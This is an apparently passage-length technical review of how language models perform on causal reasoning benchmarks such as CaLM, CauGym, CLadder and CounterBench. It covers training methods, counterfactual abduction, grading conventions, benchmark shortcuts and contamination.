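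The first stage of training, which used a few worked solutions, raised the 14-billion-parameter model's mean score by 24 points. About 20 of those points came from the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, and the score on necessity rose from 1.4% to 78.8%. Before this stage, the model probably lacked the formula for the bounds or couldn't identify the questions that required it. Reinforcement learning then brought large gains on the other five quantities, with the largest on the effect on the treated. The model improved by learning which calculation each question required, not by getting better at mathematics in general, since its average on three general mathematics tests stayed almost the same (72.7% before training and 72.9% after). What it learned is partly causal knowledge and partly the benchmark's conventions, and scores on questions from the same templates can't separate the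 two.

### Tests with less help

Chen, Chen and Lu also built harder versions of the test, with 700 questions each. In one, they reworded the questions and removed the instruction that names the quantity. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 37.5%. The trained model scored about 90%, according to the figures for each quantity in OpenCausaLab's *CauGym*, the page where the developers published the model. Chen, Chen and Lu conclude that DeepSeek-R1 relies on being told the type of task. However, the shortened congestion question asks only whether the probability would be lower and then requests "the calculation result". It doesn't specify whether that result should be the difference, the difference with its sign reversed, or the new probability. A model trained on the same kind of question will have learned which of these to report.

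The high score also depended on details of the training. When the researchers stopped rewarding the model for putting its reasoning in a set format, it did as well as before on CaLM (94.1%) but got only 65.1% without the instructions. When they trained it only on variables with meaningful names, it scored 89.1% on CaLM and 52.7% without the instructions.

The test in which every question requires adjustment for a confounder is better evidence about causal reasoning, because the instructions remain in place. DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.7% on it. The trained model scored 86.5%, which is strong evidence that it learned more than a sign convention. In one published answer, it notices that market demand affects both exercise and stress. It calculates exercise's indirect effect on sales separately for low and high demand, getting 0.0176 and 0.0227, then weights these by 0.1658 and 0.8342 and correctly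 answers 0.0219. (Exact matching is unforgiving here. Rounding the two figures to three decimals first would give 0.0222, which counts as wrong.)

The trained model's one clear weakness is natural direct effects that require adjustment, on which it scored 57.2%, compared with 94.0% on CaLM. Randomly generated problems provide little practice at this. Dai and colleagues found that 95.5% of the natural direct effects they generated involved no confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Similarly, 73.5% of their random questions about average effects required only subtracting one conditional probability from another. Qwen3-8B answered 48.6% of these easy questions correctly but only 17.8% of the rest, so a benchmark made mostly of random questions will overstate how well a model adjusts.

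For another version, Chen, Chen and Lu deleted necessary probabilities and told the models to reply "LACK_CONDITION" if they couldn't solve the problem. The trained model abstained about 86% of the time, compared with 52% after its first stage of training. It was weakest on effects on the treated (68.6%) and natural direct effects (69.6%), where it often gave a number that the data did not determine. But every question in this set is unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. The other sets did not include the instruction about abstaining, so the results don't show whether the model can tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

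The skill partly transfers to other causal tests. The trained model's score rose from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder's yes-or-no questions, but only from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR, which tests understanding of causal graphs. When Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate solutions to CauGym problems, its score on their broader selection from CaLM rose only from 60.4% to 67.1%.

### Correct formulas that a strict grader rejects

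Some tests ask for a formula instead of a number, and a correct formula can often be written in more than one way. If nothing confounds X and Y, for example, P(Y | do(X)) and P(Y | X) are equal, but a program that compares text will mark one wrong if the official answer is the other. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for a series of valid steps from the model's formula to the official one, using the ordinary rules of probability and Pearl's do-calculus. The three rules of do-calculus state when a causal graph allows us to drop an observation, drop an intervention, or replace an intervention with an observation.

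They applied it to four small models' answers to CLadder questions:

| | Same text as the key | GPT-4o as judge | Derivable from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

Strict grading rejected more than a third of Mistral's correct answers, but very few from the two models that already wrote in the expected style. Most of the wrongly rejected answers replaced an intervention with an observation where the graph allowed it. Using another language model as the judge was not a safe alternative, since GPT-4o rejected many correct answers from those two models. The program can work from a graph that the tested model drew, so it may accept a formula because it fits a mistaken graph.

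Numerical grading avoids this problem because equivalent formulas give the same value. But it gives no credit for a correct formula followed by a calculation error, and CauGym's low scores may partly reflect such errors.

### Effect sizes from memory

Models can also supply effect sizes without any data, which is closer to recalling causal facts than to applying causal rules. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven published causal graphs, on subjects such as food security, household spending and the wasting disease cachexia. For each variable, the researchers gave a model the direct causes, with descriptions, units and plausible ranges, and asked for a linear equation. Each coefficient is the amount the variable changes when one cause rises by one unit. The researchers then compared the model's coefficients with the published ones.

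Accuracy varied widely from graph to graph. On a scaled measure of error, where zero is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored 0.11 for food security and 1.96 for household spending, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.24 and 1.00. Each was the most accurate of the four models on three graphs. Both gave different coefficients when asked the same question again, even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was more consistent but usually less accurate.

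The researchers then added false arrows to the spending graph, one at a time. A good answer would give the false cause a coefficient near zero and leave the other coefficients unchanged. Errors grew with every false arrow for three of the models but fell for GPT-5.4, in one case from 1.96 to 0.90. That drop isn't reassuring either, because false information caused it.

The published coefficients are also limited, since each set comes from a particular dataset. A model could estimate the general effect of income on spending reasonably well and still miss the value for one group of households. Even so, estimates that change from one request to the next are unsuitable for medical decisions, and Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using them there.

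### Newer models and running code

The large models in the CaLM table date from 2025, and newer ones should do better. According to He and colleagues, some recent models score close to perfect on CLadder, whose problems have only a few variables. But GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, struggled with the harder problems in Dai and colleagues' test. It got 58% of average effects right, 41% of effects on the treated and 35% of natural indirect effects. Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain these scores, because a program computed the answers exactly and a hand check of 50 questions found no errors. Dai and colleagues did not test the full-sized GPT-5.4.

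Chen, Chen and Lu classified the errors that three versions of their 14-billion-parameter model made on CaLM: one given only the first stage of training, one then trained to imitate more worked solutions, and one then trained with reinforcement learning instead. Arithmetic slips accounted for no more than 2% of answers on any task, so a calculator would not have helped much. Far more errors came from choosing the wrong variables to adjust for, or from output that broke down into repetition.

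If a question gives all the probabilities, the model can run code instead of choosing an adjustment formula. A short program can list every combination of the variables' values (only 1,024 for ten yes-or-no variables), replace the treatment's equation as in the hospital example, and calculate the average effect. Some of Dai and colleagues' questions already come as Python programs of this kind, with an instruction not to run them. CaLM's questions each give only about three probabilities, too few to rebuild the whole system, so the model still has to choose the formula. Running code also can't determine the order of subtraction used in the answer key.

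## Counterfactual questions and long chains of steps

An average effect is not enough to work out what would have happened in one particular case. The hospital's treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.20, but a patient who took it and recovered may want to know whether they would have recovered without it. The answer depends on what we can infer about that patient from the outcome.

### The three steps

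Take a model with two equations:

Y = 2X + U

Z = 3Y + V

The random terms U and V average zero over all cases. In one case we observe X = 1, Y = 5 and Z = 16. What would Z have been if X had been 0?

1. Infer this case's random terms from the observations. U = 5 − 2 × 1 = 3, and V = 16 − 3 × 5 = 1.
2. Change the cause. Set X to 0 and keep U and V as they are.
3. Recompute. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3, and Z = 3 × 3 + 1 = 10.

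Researchers call the first step abduction. A model that skips it and leaves U and V at their average of zero will answer 0, the average of Z under do(X=0). This correctly answers an intervention question, but it ignores everything we know about this case. A model that infers U but omits V will answer 9.

Observations often narrow down a random term without determining its exact value. In the hospital model, a severe patient recovers with treatment if u_Y is below 0.5, and without treatment if it is below 0.3. If a treated severe patient recovered, u_Y must have been below 0.5, so the chance that they would have recovered without treatment is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%, compared with only 30% among all severe patients.

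The benchmark *CausalT5k* (2026) adds a third label, "conditional", for counterfactual questions that don't give enough information for a yes or a no. One of its examples is overdetermination, where two causes are each enough for the effect. But overdetermination alone doesn't leave the answer open. In Pearl's example of the two riflemen, the prisoner would certainly still have died if one of them had not fired. The answer is open only if we don't know whether the second cause would have been enough.

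### Tests that leave out the first step

Many questions that sound counterfactual don't require abduction, which means inferring the random terms for a single case. If a question supplies those terms, the model only has to change the cause and recompute, as it would for an intervention. CauGym's questions about the effect of treatment on the treated give probabilities for whole groups, so they don't require abduction either.

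*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that does require this, using short computer programs. In one program, r is a hidden whole number from 2 to 8. If the input x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program received x = 20 and returned 23. Then r must be 3, because an r of 5 or more would have given at least 100. If x had been 10, the program would have returned 3 − 10 = −7.

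For comparison, the researchers also asked each question with r revealed. o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate when r was hidden. The program and the change to x were the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that inferring the hidden value caused much of the difficulty. The models also repeatedly failed at that step in their written working.

Some of the programs return only a remainder, so several hidden values can fit one observation. If the program above returned the remainder after division by 5, an input of 20 and an output of 0 would fit r = 5, 6, 7 or 8. With x = 10, those values would give outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a complete answer lists all four.

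*Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides counterfactual reasoning into two tasks, recognising that the situation has changed and reasoning coherently about the new one. The wrong answer of 0 in the example with U and V shows that a model could do both and still fail. That answer accounts for the change to X and its arithmetic is consistent, but it leaves out the information in the observation.

### How errors build up

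Large graphs require many steps, and one mistake can spoil the answer. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.98, its errors are independent, and it never checks its work. The chance that it gets 20 steps right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Using the same assumptions, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s, when the accuracy per step is p:

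H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The success rate falls to one half after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 346 steps at 99.8%. A small difference in accuracy on short questions can therefore become a large one on long questions.

This simple model does not account for self-checking. If the language model corrects nine out of ten mistakes without introducing new ones, its error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and it gets all 20 steps right 96% of the time. One way to check a counterfactual is to put U = 3 and V = 1 back into the original equations, which should return the observed 5 and 16. This catches errors in the first step but not in the other two. A language model that has misread the graph may also misread it when checking, in which case its errors are not independent.

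Sinha and colleagues tested how far the assumptions hold with a task that involves no causal reasoning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models that answered without writing out their steps made more mistakes afterwards. Telling these models to check their answers did not completely fix this. The planted errors did not affect the reasoning versions of Qwen3.

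In a single reply, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 additions. Adding numbers is easier than working out what an observation implies about a random term, but the number of steps alone poorly explains why a model as strong as GPT-5 fails on a graph of ten variables.

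### Necessity and sufficiency in 2024

*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) describes an early test of counterfactual answers, which applies the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency from the earlier table to short maths problems. In the simplest problem, the cause is that a number from 1 to 400 is divisible by 3, and the outcome is that it is divisible by 6.

Of these, 66 are divisible by 6. None of the 66 would be divisible by 6 if it were not divisible by 3, so the probability of necessity is 1. Another 267 numbers are not divisible by 3. If they were, the 134 even ones would be divisible by 6, so the probability of sufficiency is 134/267, or 0.50. The researchers asked GPT models about each number as it is and again under the changed assumption, then calculated the two probabilities from the answers. GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 for necessity and 0.505 for sufficiency.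 GPT-3.5 was almost perfect on the ordinary questions but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong.

GPT-4 matched the true values only on this problem, the easiest of the three in the main experiment. However, the measure is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a model is told that none of the 400 numbers is divisible by 3 but still says that 5% of them are divisible by 6. The estimated probability of necessity is then:

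(66/400 − 0.05) / (66/400) = 0.70

An error rate of 20% gives −0.21, which is impossible for a probability. González and Nori regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because a low error rate can hide a poor grasp of what is necessary for what. But a model that usually answers correctly can therefore still produce an estimate far from the truth. The divisibility problem is also a strange test of causal reasoning, since the model has to suppose that a number such as 10 is divisible by 3. A model that answers that 10 is still not divisible by 6 may be rejecting an impossible premise.

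### Do the parts agree with the whole?

A model could answer questions about each part of a causal graph correctly and still be wrong about the whole. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, tested this with the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the chance that an outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. If every path from X to Y passes through C, then:

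PNS(X to Y) = PNS(X to C) × PNS(C to Y)

X makes the difference to Y only if X makes the difference to C and C makes the difference to Y. If the chances of these are 0.8 and 0.5, the chance for the whole path is 0.4. Multiplying them assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no cause ever prevents its effect. If X prevented C and C prevented Y, for example, X would bring about Y even though both chances were zero.

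The test was a puzzle about a party where each guest is happy if they get enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. The model reads how many candies everyone got and says whether a particular guest is happy. It then answers again, assuming another guest is happy regardless of how many candies they got. The first guest influences the last only through two others, so there are three ways to split this chain of influence into parts. For each split, multiplying the probabilities for the parts should give the probability for the whole chain. The researchers estimated each probability 1,000 times from the model's yes-or-no answers and counted how many estimates were within 10% of the true value.

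Of the seven models, only OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was reliably right about both the parts and the whole. GPT-4o did badly until the prompt included two worked examples. With them, on average more than 77% of its estimates for the parts and more than 95% of the products were close enough, but none of its estimates for the whole were. The other five models also got no estimates for the whole close enough. A model can score zero this way without getting every yes-or-no answer wrong, because a modest share of mistakes can push an estimate outside the 10% limit.

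For most models, errors grew steadily with the number of mediators between cause and effect. When GPT-4o was given worked examples, its average error was more than ten times as large for six mediators as for three. Its written answers sometimes left out one of a guest's causes or stopped before the end of the chain. For problems like this one, a user could ask GPT-4o about the parts and have ordinary software multiply the results. The experiment used a single puzzle and models from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how newer models handle larger graphs.

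### Training by reward and by examples

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separated the level of a question (association, intervention or counterfactual) from its size, measured by the number of variables that affect the answer. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program can check whether the answer is right.) Each problem included a graph of ten yes-or-no variables with all the probabilities.

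When the full causal model is available, questions about interventions are usually easier than questions about associations, because setting a variable takes less work than reasoning backwards from an observation. A counterfactual question requires reasoning backwards first and then doing a new calculation. One standard method is the twin network, which consists of two copies of the causal graph, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. The copies share their random terms, so anything inferred about those terms from the first copy also applies to the second.

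The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters in two ways. In reward training, the models wrote out their working and earned a reward for a correct final answer. In example training, they learned from questions paired with answers, and they answered without working. When the models were tested on the same level of question they had trained on, reward training worked better for the two larger models on associations and interventions. Example training worked better for the smallest model, and for all three models on counterfactuals.

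This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of writing out the reasoning, which matters a great deal by itself. On questions about associations and interventions, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step with no extra training beat the one trained on examples. Reward training worked better than training on examples when many variables mattered to the question, but worse when few did.

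The models made many of their mistakes while deriving the formula, before doing any arithmetic. They wrongly assumed that variables were independent, dropped terms from sums, or treated interventions as observations. They also sometimes copied the wrong probability or miscalculated. Reward training reduced these errors in the two larger models, partly by changing how they added up probabilities.

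A model might be asked for the probability of the last variable in a chain of ten on-off variables when the first is set. It can write one sum over every combination of the eight variables in between, which has 256 terms of nine factors each. Or it can work along the chain, calculating each variable's probability from the one before, which takes eight sums of two terms. After reward training, the larger models used the second method more often. The smallest model rarely succeeded with either method and learned to state a number without calculating it.

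On counterfactual questions, the researchers found no attempt to infer the random terms or draw a twin network in any of the working they read, before or after training. Explaining the twin network in the prompt made little difference. Instructions helped much more on Corr2Cause, but that test used a newer model and required no numerical calculation. Reward training strengthens approaches that already succeed some of the time, so it can't help much if a model never tries the first step.

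Vashishtha and colleagues had better results with reward training. They trained small models on programs with simple "if" conditions, then tested them on programs with loops and other unfamiliar structures. Reward training raised accuracy on programs to 1.5–2 times its original level and also improved accuracy on word problems. Training the models to imitate a stronger model's working helped on familiar programs but made them worse on unfamiliar ones. The hidden numbers in these programs often have only a few possible values, so a model can sometimes succeed by trying each one. Lu and colleagues' problems require probabilities over many random terms, correct to two decimal places, so successes early in training are much rarer.

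### Training on larger and larger simulators

A language model that fails on large causal systems might learn by starting with small ones. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had GPT-5 write causal models as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program with one variable changed gives the right answer to a question about that change. Some programs used meaningless four-letter names, and others used medical terms.

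The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B only on the programs with meaningless names. It attempted the problems, and they trained it further on its correct solutions. It began with two variables and moved on to four, six and eight. For the same number of training questions, this worked better than using only the smallest or only the largest programs. The test used new programs with one to ten variables:

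| Correct answers (%) | Meaningless names: intervention | Meaningless names: counterfactual | Medical terms: intervention | Medical terms: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 15.5 | 13.9 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after | 34.9 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6 | 22.3 | 28.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.7 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 44.4 | 61.3 | 60.4 |

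The trained model almost matched GPT-5.5 on counterfactuals with meaningless names, but scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5 on medical ones. Some of what it learned carried over to medical programs and to programs written out in English. The same method raised the average score of Llama 3.2 3B on meaningless names from 10.6% to 40.6%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved about as much when trained on programs it had written itself as on programs written by GPT-5, so the gains don't depend on a stronger model supplying the problems. Recalling causal facts could hardly produce the gains either, since the names mean nothing.

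The trained model did better on counterfactuals than on interventions, which is surprising because counterfactuals require an extra step. The grading may explain this. When several hidden values fit the observations, CauSim accepts any outcome that one of them would produce. In the remainder example above, it would accept any one of 0, 1, 2 or 3, while Vashishtha and colleagues look for all four. A model can therefore score well on CauSim without recognizing that the question has more than one possible answer.

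The scores are also low partly because an answer must give the value of every variable, so one error makes the whole answer wrong. Astorga and colleagues note that they did not match settings across model families. The table is better evidence of how much training helped Qwen2.5-3B than of the limits of GPT-5.5.

### Backup causes

Even a correct counterfactual can lead to the wrong conclusion about what caused an event. Suppose a pump fills a tank, but a standby pump would have started and filled it if the first had been off. Someone who asks only "would the tank have filled anyway?" will conclude that the first pump did not fill it. The probability of necessity is also zero here, although the first pump did fill the tank.

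Philosophers study such cases with neuron diagrams, in which events trigger or block one another. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, described 25 of these diagrams in words and asked models whether the last event happened and what caused it. In the best-known diagram, C triggers D, which triggers E. A would have triggered E through B, but C blocks B. If A and C both occur, the usual verdict is that C and D caused E and that A did not.

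Checking one link at a time gives the right answer here. With B blocked, E would not have happened without D, and D would not have happened without C. But this method fails in other cases. Suppose a power surge trips a circuit breaker, which protects a computer from the surge. Each event caused the next, but few people would say that the surge kept the computer safe.

GPT-4 handled the backup case correctly. On a diagram with the same structure as the power surge, it said that the last event did not happen because something that would have blocked it was absent, which is backwards. It was wrong in only two of the 25 diagrams about whether the last event happened, but it identified the causes correctly in 13. GPT-3.5 identified them correctly in one. Those tests took place in 2023 and early 2024. Vervoort and Nikolaev also tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini in February 2025,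 and they report that advanced chatbots can already identify causes in some cases that philosophers still debate.

The test is small, and its answer key depends partly on judgement. For diagrams not taken from a standard book on causation, Vervoort and Nikolaev based the answers on their own intuitions and a definition of cause that they developed during the study. The backup diagram comes from that book, and the question uses the same letters as the book's figure, so GPT-4 may have learned the accepted answer from philosophers' discussions of it.

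## Whether a high benchmark score shows causal reasoning

A model can answer a causal question correctly without causal reasoning. It may have seen the question in training, or it may use a shortcut, a surface pattern that happens to predict the answer. Much of the argument about how often this happens concerns CLadder, one of the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning. Zhijing Jin, who also led the work on Corr2Cause, released it with other colleagues in 2023. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that more than 380 papers have cited CLadder and more than 20 other evaluations have used its questions. They think recent models probably get their high CLadder scores by using shortcuts.

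### How CLadder makes its questions

For each question, a program picks a question type, a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a set of probabilities, and a story that names the variables. Templates turn these into English, and another program calculates the answer, which is always yes or no. The ten question types cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a model has to extract the causal structure from the wording and then apply the rules of causal inference to it.

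A CLadder question about the hospital would describe a self-contained world, list the three arrows, give some probabilities and ask whether treatment makes recovery more likely. Seven probabilities describe the hospital completely: one for severity, two for treatment and four for recovery. CLadder supplies everything needed for the answer, so, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, it doesn't test whether a model withholds judgment when the evidence is insufficient.

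In 2023 GPT-4 answered 62.03% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its score rose to 70.40% with CausalCoT, a prompt that asks the model to work through six steps: draw the causal graph, name the type of question, write the question in formal notation, collect the numbers supplied, derive a formula, and calculate.

### The rise to more than 90%

Newer models do better without that prompt. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets*, tested 13 models on 1,000 CLadder questions and two altered versions of each. GPT-4o got 82.0% right when asked directly and 79.6% with the six-step prompt. DeepSeek-R1 got 88.1%. Counterfactual questions were still the hardest. On the unaltered questions, the models averaged 67% on counterfactuals and 84% at each of the other two levels. When GPT-4o wrote code for the DoWhy library and used the result,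 it reached 90.8% overall and its weakness on counterfactuals disappeared.

Shrestha and colleagues also read 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. The model had misunderstood the question's causal relationships in 42, used the wrong formula in 27, answered by intuition in 23, and taken the wrong numbers from the question in eight. Most of these errors are failures to apply causal rules, which CLadder is meant to detect.

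Clarke and colleagues used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions and gave them to a range of models, including several from 2026. Models scored much higher when allowed to reason before answering. GPT-5.2 rose from 76.3% to 91.7%, GPT-5.5 from 81.4% to 94.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 84.4% to 93.5%.

### A simple program that scores 87%

Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many small decision trees, on most of the new questions and tested it on the rest. Its input was a list of features of each question instead of the text itself. The features included the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, how those probabilities compared in size, and whether phrases like "less likely" appeared. The forest answered 86.8% of the test questions correctly.

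The program that generates CLadder's questions leaves patterns that let a model answer correctly without causal reasoning. Many questions about average effects give the probability of the outcome without the treatment and with it, then ask either whether the treatment raises that probability or whether it lowers it. Comparing the first two numbers and checking which version is asked almost always gives the right answer, even when the question contains seven numbers. The answer to a question about colliders depends only on whether it asks if X affects Y or if X does not affect Y.

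An earlier study had found little wrong with CLadder. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks, mostly from single words and pairs of words. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky guesses:

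κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of answers predicted correctly, and P_e is the share expected from guessing. Nine of the 19 benchmarks scored above 0.2, the usual threshold for a small but detectable agreement. According to Clarke and colleagues, CLadder was among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. But if yes and no answers are equally common, the forest's score gives (0.868 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.74. The forest probably scored higher than the word classifiers because it could compare the numbers in a question, which they could not do.

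Comparing numbers can be part of sound causal reasoning. When nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome, the correct method is to compare the probability of the outcome with and without the treatment. If X and Y are connected only through a common effect, X can't affect Y whatever the probabilities are, so the graph alone gives the right answer.

A confounder can make the comparison misleading, as it did with the hospital's raw recovery rates. Comparing only the mild patients would have given the right direction. The pattern would often fail if CLadder contained many reversals like the one in the raw rates.

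A shortcut that exists is not necessarily one that language models use. The forest learned from thousands of questions with their answers, so it had every chance to find the patterns. Its scores on particular types of question can be compared with those of models that reasoned before answering:

| Correct answers (%) | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
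| Effect on the treated | 99.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Collider | 100.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

The models don't seem to rely on the forest's shortcuts, because their strengths and weaknesses differ from the forest's. On counterfactual questions with fixed rules and no probabilities, such as Pearl's example of the two riflemen, the forest does no better than guessing, while the models get 89% to 94%. The collider questions have the simplest shortcut, but GPT-5.2 answers only 59% of them correctly.

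The wording may explain the low collider scores. These questions state a correlation and ask whether it means that X does not affect Y. The answer key says "yes" because the graph has no arrow from X to Y, but a reader could reasonably answer "no" because a correlation doesn't show that X has no effect on Y. The three models' nearly identical scores on effects on the treated also suggest that they read some questions differently from the key. The difference may be in the order of subtraction, as in the traffic congestion problem.

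### Exposure to CLadder in training

Contamination is harder to rule out than use of the forest's shortcuts. CLadder's questions and the program that writes them have been public since 2023, and many websites hold copies. To measure the effect of exposure, Clarke and colleagues took four open models whose training data probably didn't include CLadder and trained them on its public questions. The models initially scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The model with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as the one with 32 billion, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that both were learning superficial patterns.

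Exposure could therefore produce scores like those of the recent GPT models, but there is less evidence that it did. Shrestha and colleagues tested their 13 models for memorisation and found no sign that any had memorised CLadder questions. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on the new questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four public sets, so it had no real advantage on questions it might have seen. Two of the public sets use the same stories but with the effects in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 did equally well on both, so it was not simply remembering which answer went with which story.

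The models may still be relying on familiarity with CLadder's templates. A model that has read thousands of such questions may recognise each type and know which numbers matter. But that doesn't easily explain why reasoning raises the same model's score by 9 to 15 points. A cleaner test would use a reasoning model whose training data are entirely public. Clarke and colleagues tested two models with public training data, OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, but only in versions without extended reasoning.

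### Taking information away

Clarke and colleagues also removed the causal graph, the background statement or both from the questions, and the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They consider this strong evidence that the models were not using formal causal reasoning, because an effect may have no single correct value when the graph is unknown.

They are right that the graph matters in principle. The hospital's recovery rates would fit several graphs, some of which would require a different calculation. But the models had to answer yes or no, and the rest of a question is often enough to infer the graph. Anyone who reads separate recovery rates for severe and mild cases, and the share of cases that are severe, will probably assume that severity affects recovery and adjust for it. A model that makes the same assumption is using causal knowledge sensibly.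 Replacing the graph with one that changes the answer, as Sun and colleagues did with Qwen3.5-27B on Corr2Cause, would be a more revealing test.

In a harsher version, Clarke and colleagues deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above 50%, the accuracy they expected from a model that could no longer calculate the answer.

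However, 50% is too low an expectation. Suppose a question asks which of two probabilities is larger, each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one is missing. If the visible one is 0.9, the missing one is smaller nine times out of ten. Always guessing the more likely answer is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), where p is the visible number. This averages 0.75 over all values of p, which is 25 percentage points above chance. CLadder's numbers may not be spread so evenly, and many of its questions need more than two, so this calculation doesn't predict the models' scores, but it shows that an informed guess can do much better than a coin toss. Even with every number removed, a model can still guess the direction of an effect from the story.

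Clarke and colleagues found that deleting a single word or part of a word could sharply change GPT-5.2's accuracy, though the deleted text had no bearing on the answer. They asked the model the same question 100 times, then another 100 times for each deletion. On one question it was always right until they removed "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question it was right only 8% of the time, and several different deletions raised that to almost 100%.

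These questions were about the overall probability of an outcome, which can be calculated as a weighted average without causal reasoning. GPT-5.2 also seems to have answered them without reasoning first. Without reasoning, it got 74.9% of such questions right on the full test, compared with 99.1% when it reasoned. The experiment is good evidence that immediate answers are unreliable, but weaker evidence about models that write out their working.

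### Chance scores on CounterBench

A real skill should carry over to other tests. *CounterBench* has 1,200 counterfactual questions about causal graphs whose variables have nonsense names. Clarke and colleagues gave it to seven GPT models, testing two of them both with and without reasoning. They scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. The four open models, here trained on 4,000 CLadder examples, scored between 59.2% and 71.5%.

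The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may explain the low scores of models that had no chance to write out their working. But it doesn't explain the scores of GPT-5.5 (50.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (52.1%) when they reasoned before replying. Both models had correctly answered more than 93% of CLadder's counterfactuals with fixed rules.

The strongest models also did no better than the weakest on CounterBench, which is odd. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, scored 50.5% without any training on CLadder. Large reasoning models usually do far better than that on causal problems, including newly generated ones such as the exams in CausalDS. Either untrained models can't do CounterBench's problems at all, or its answer key follows different conventions from the ones the models use.

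The answer to a counterfactual question can depend on convention. If a question states that A causes B and asks whether B would have occurred without A, the answer is "no" when A is the only possible cause and unknown when there may be others. A benchmark that allows only yes or no has to make clear which assumption applies. Clarke and colleagues don't report whether they checked CounterBench's answers by hand, or whether the reasoning models tended to give the same wrong answers.

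The answer key can't be random, because then the forest would also have scored about 50%. The benchmark's developers also found that models improved considerably when a procedure led them through repeated attempts and backtracking. But without a check of the questions and answers, the chance-level scores are weak evidence that reasoning models can't handle counterfactuals.

The forest's result is also hard to reconcile with the shortcut explanation. The patterns it learned evidently carry over from CLadder to CounterBench, so if the GPT models had learned the same patterns, they should have scored above chance on both. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models don't seem to rely on the features that helped the forest. The models might use other shortcuts that work only on CLadder, but nobody has identified any.

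### How to judge a causal test

Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 datasets and tasks in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* and proposed four criteria for a good benchmark. It should ask about interventions or counterfactuals, allow open answers, let the tester add variables gradually, and prevent the model from answering from memory. They called CLadder perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark of its time, although its yes-or-no format doesn't allow open answers. Asking for the size of an effect would stop a model from succeeding by comparing two numbers, but would introduce the disputes over signs and formats that affect CaLM.

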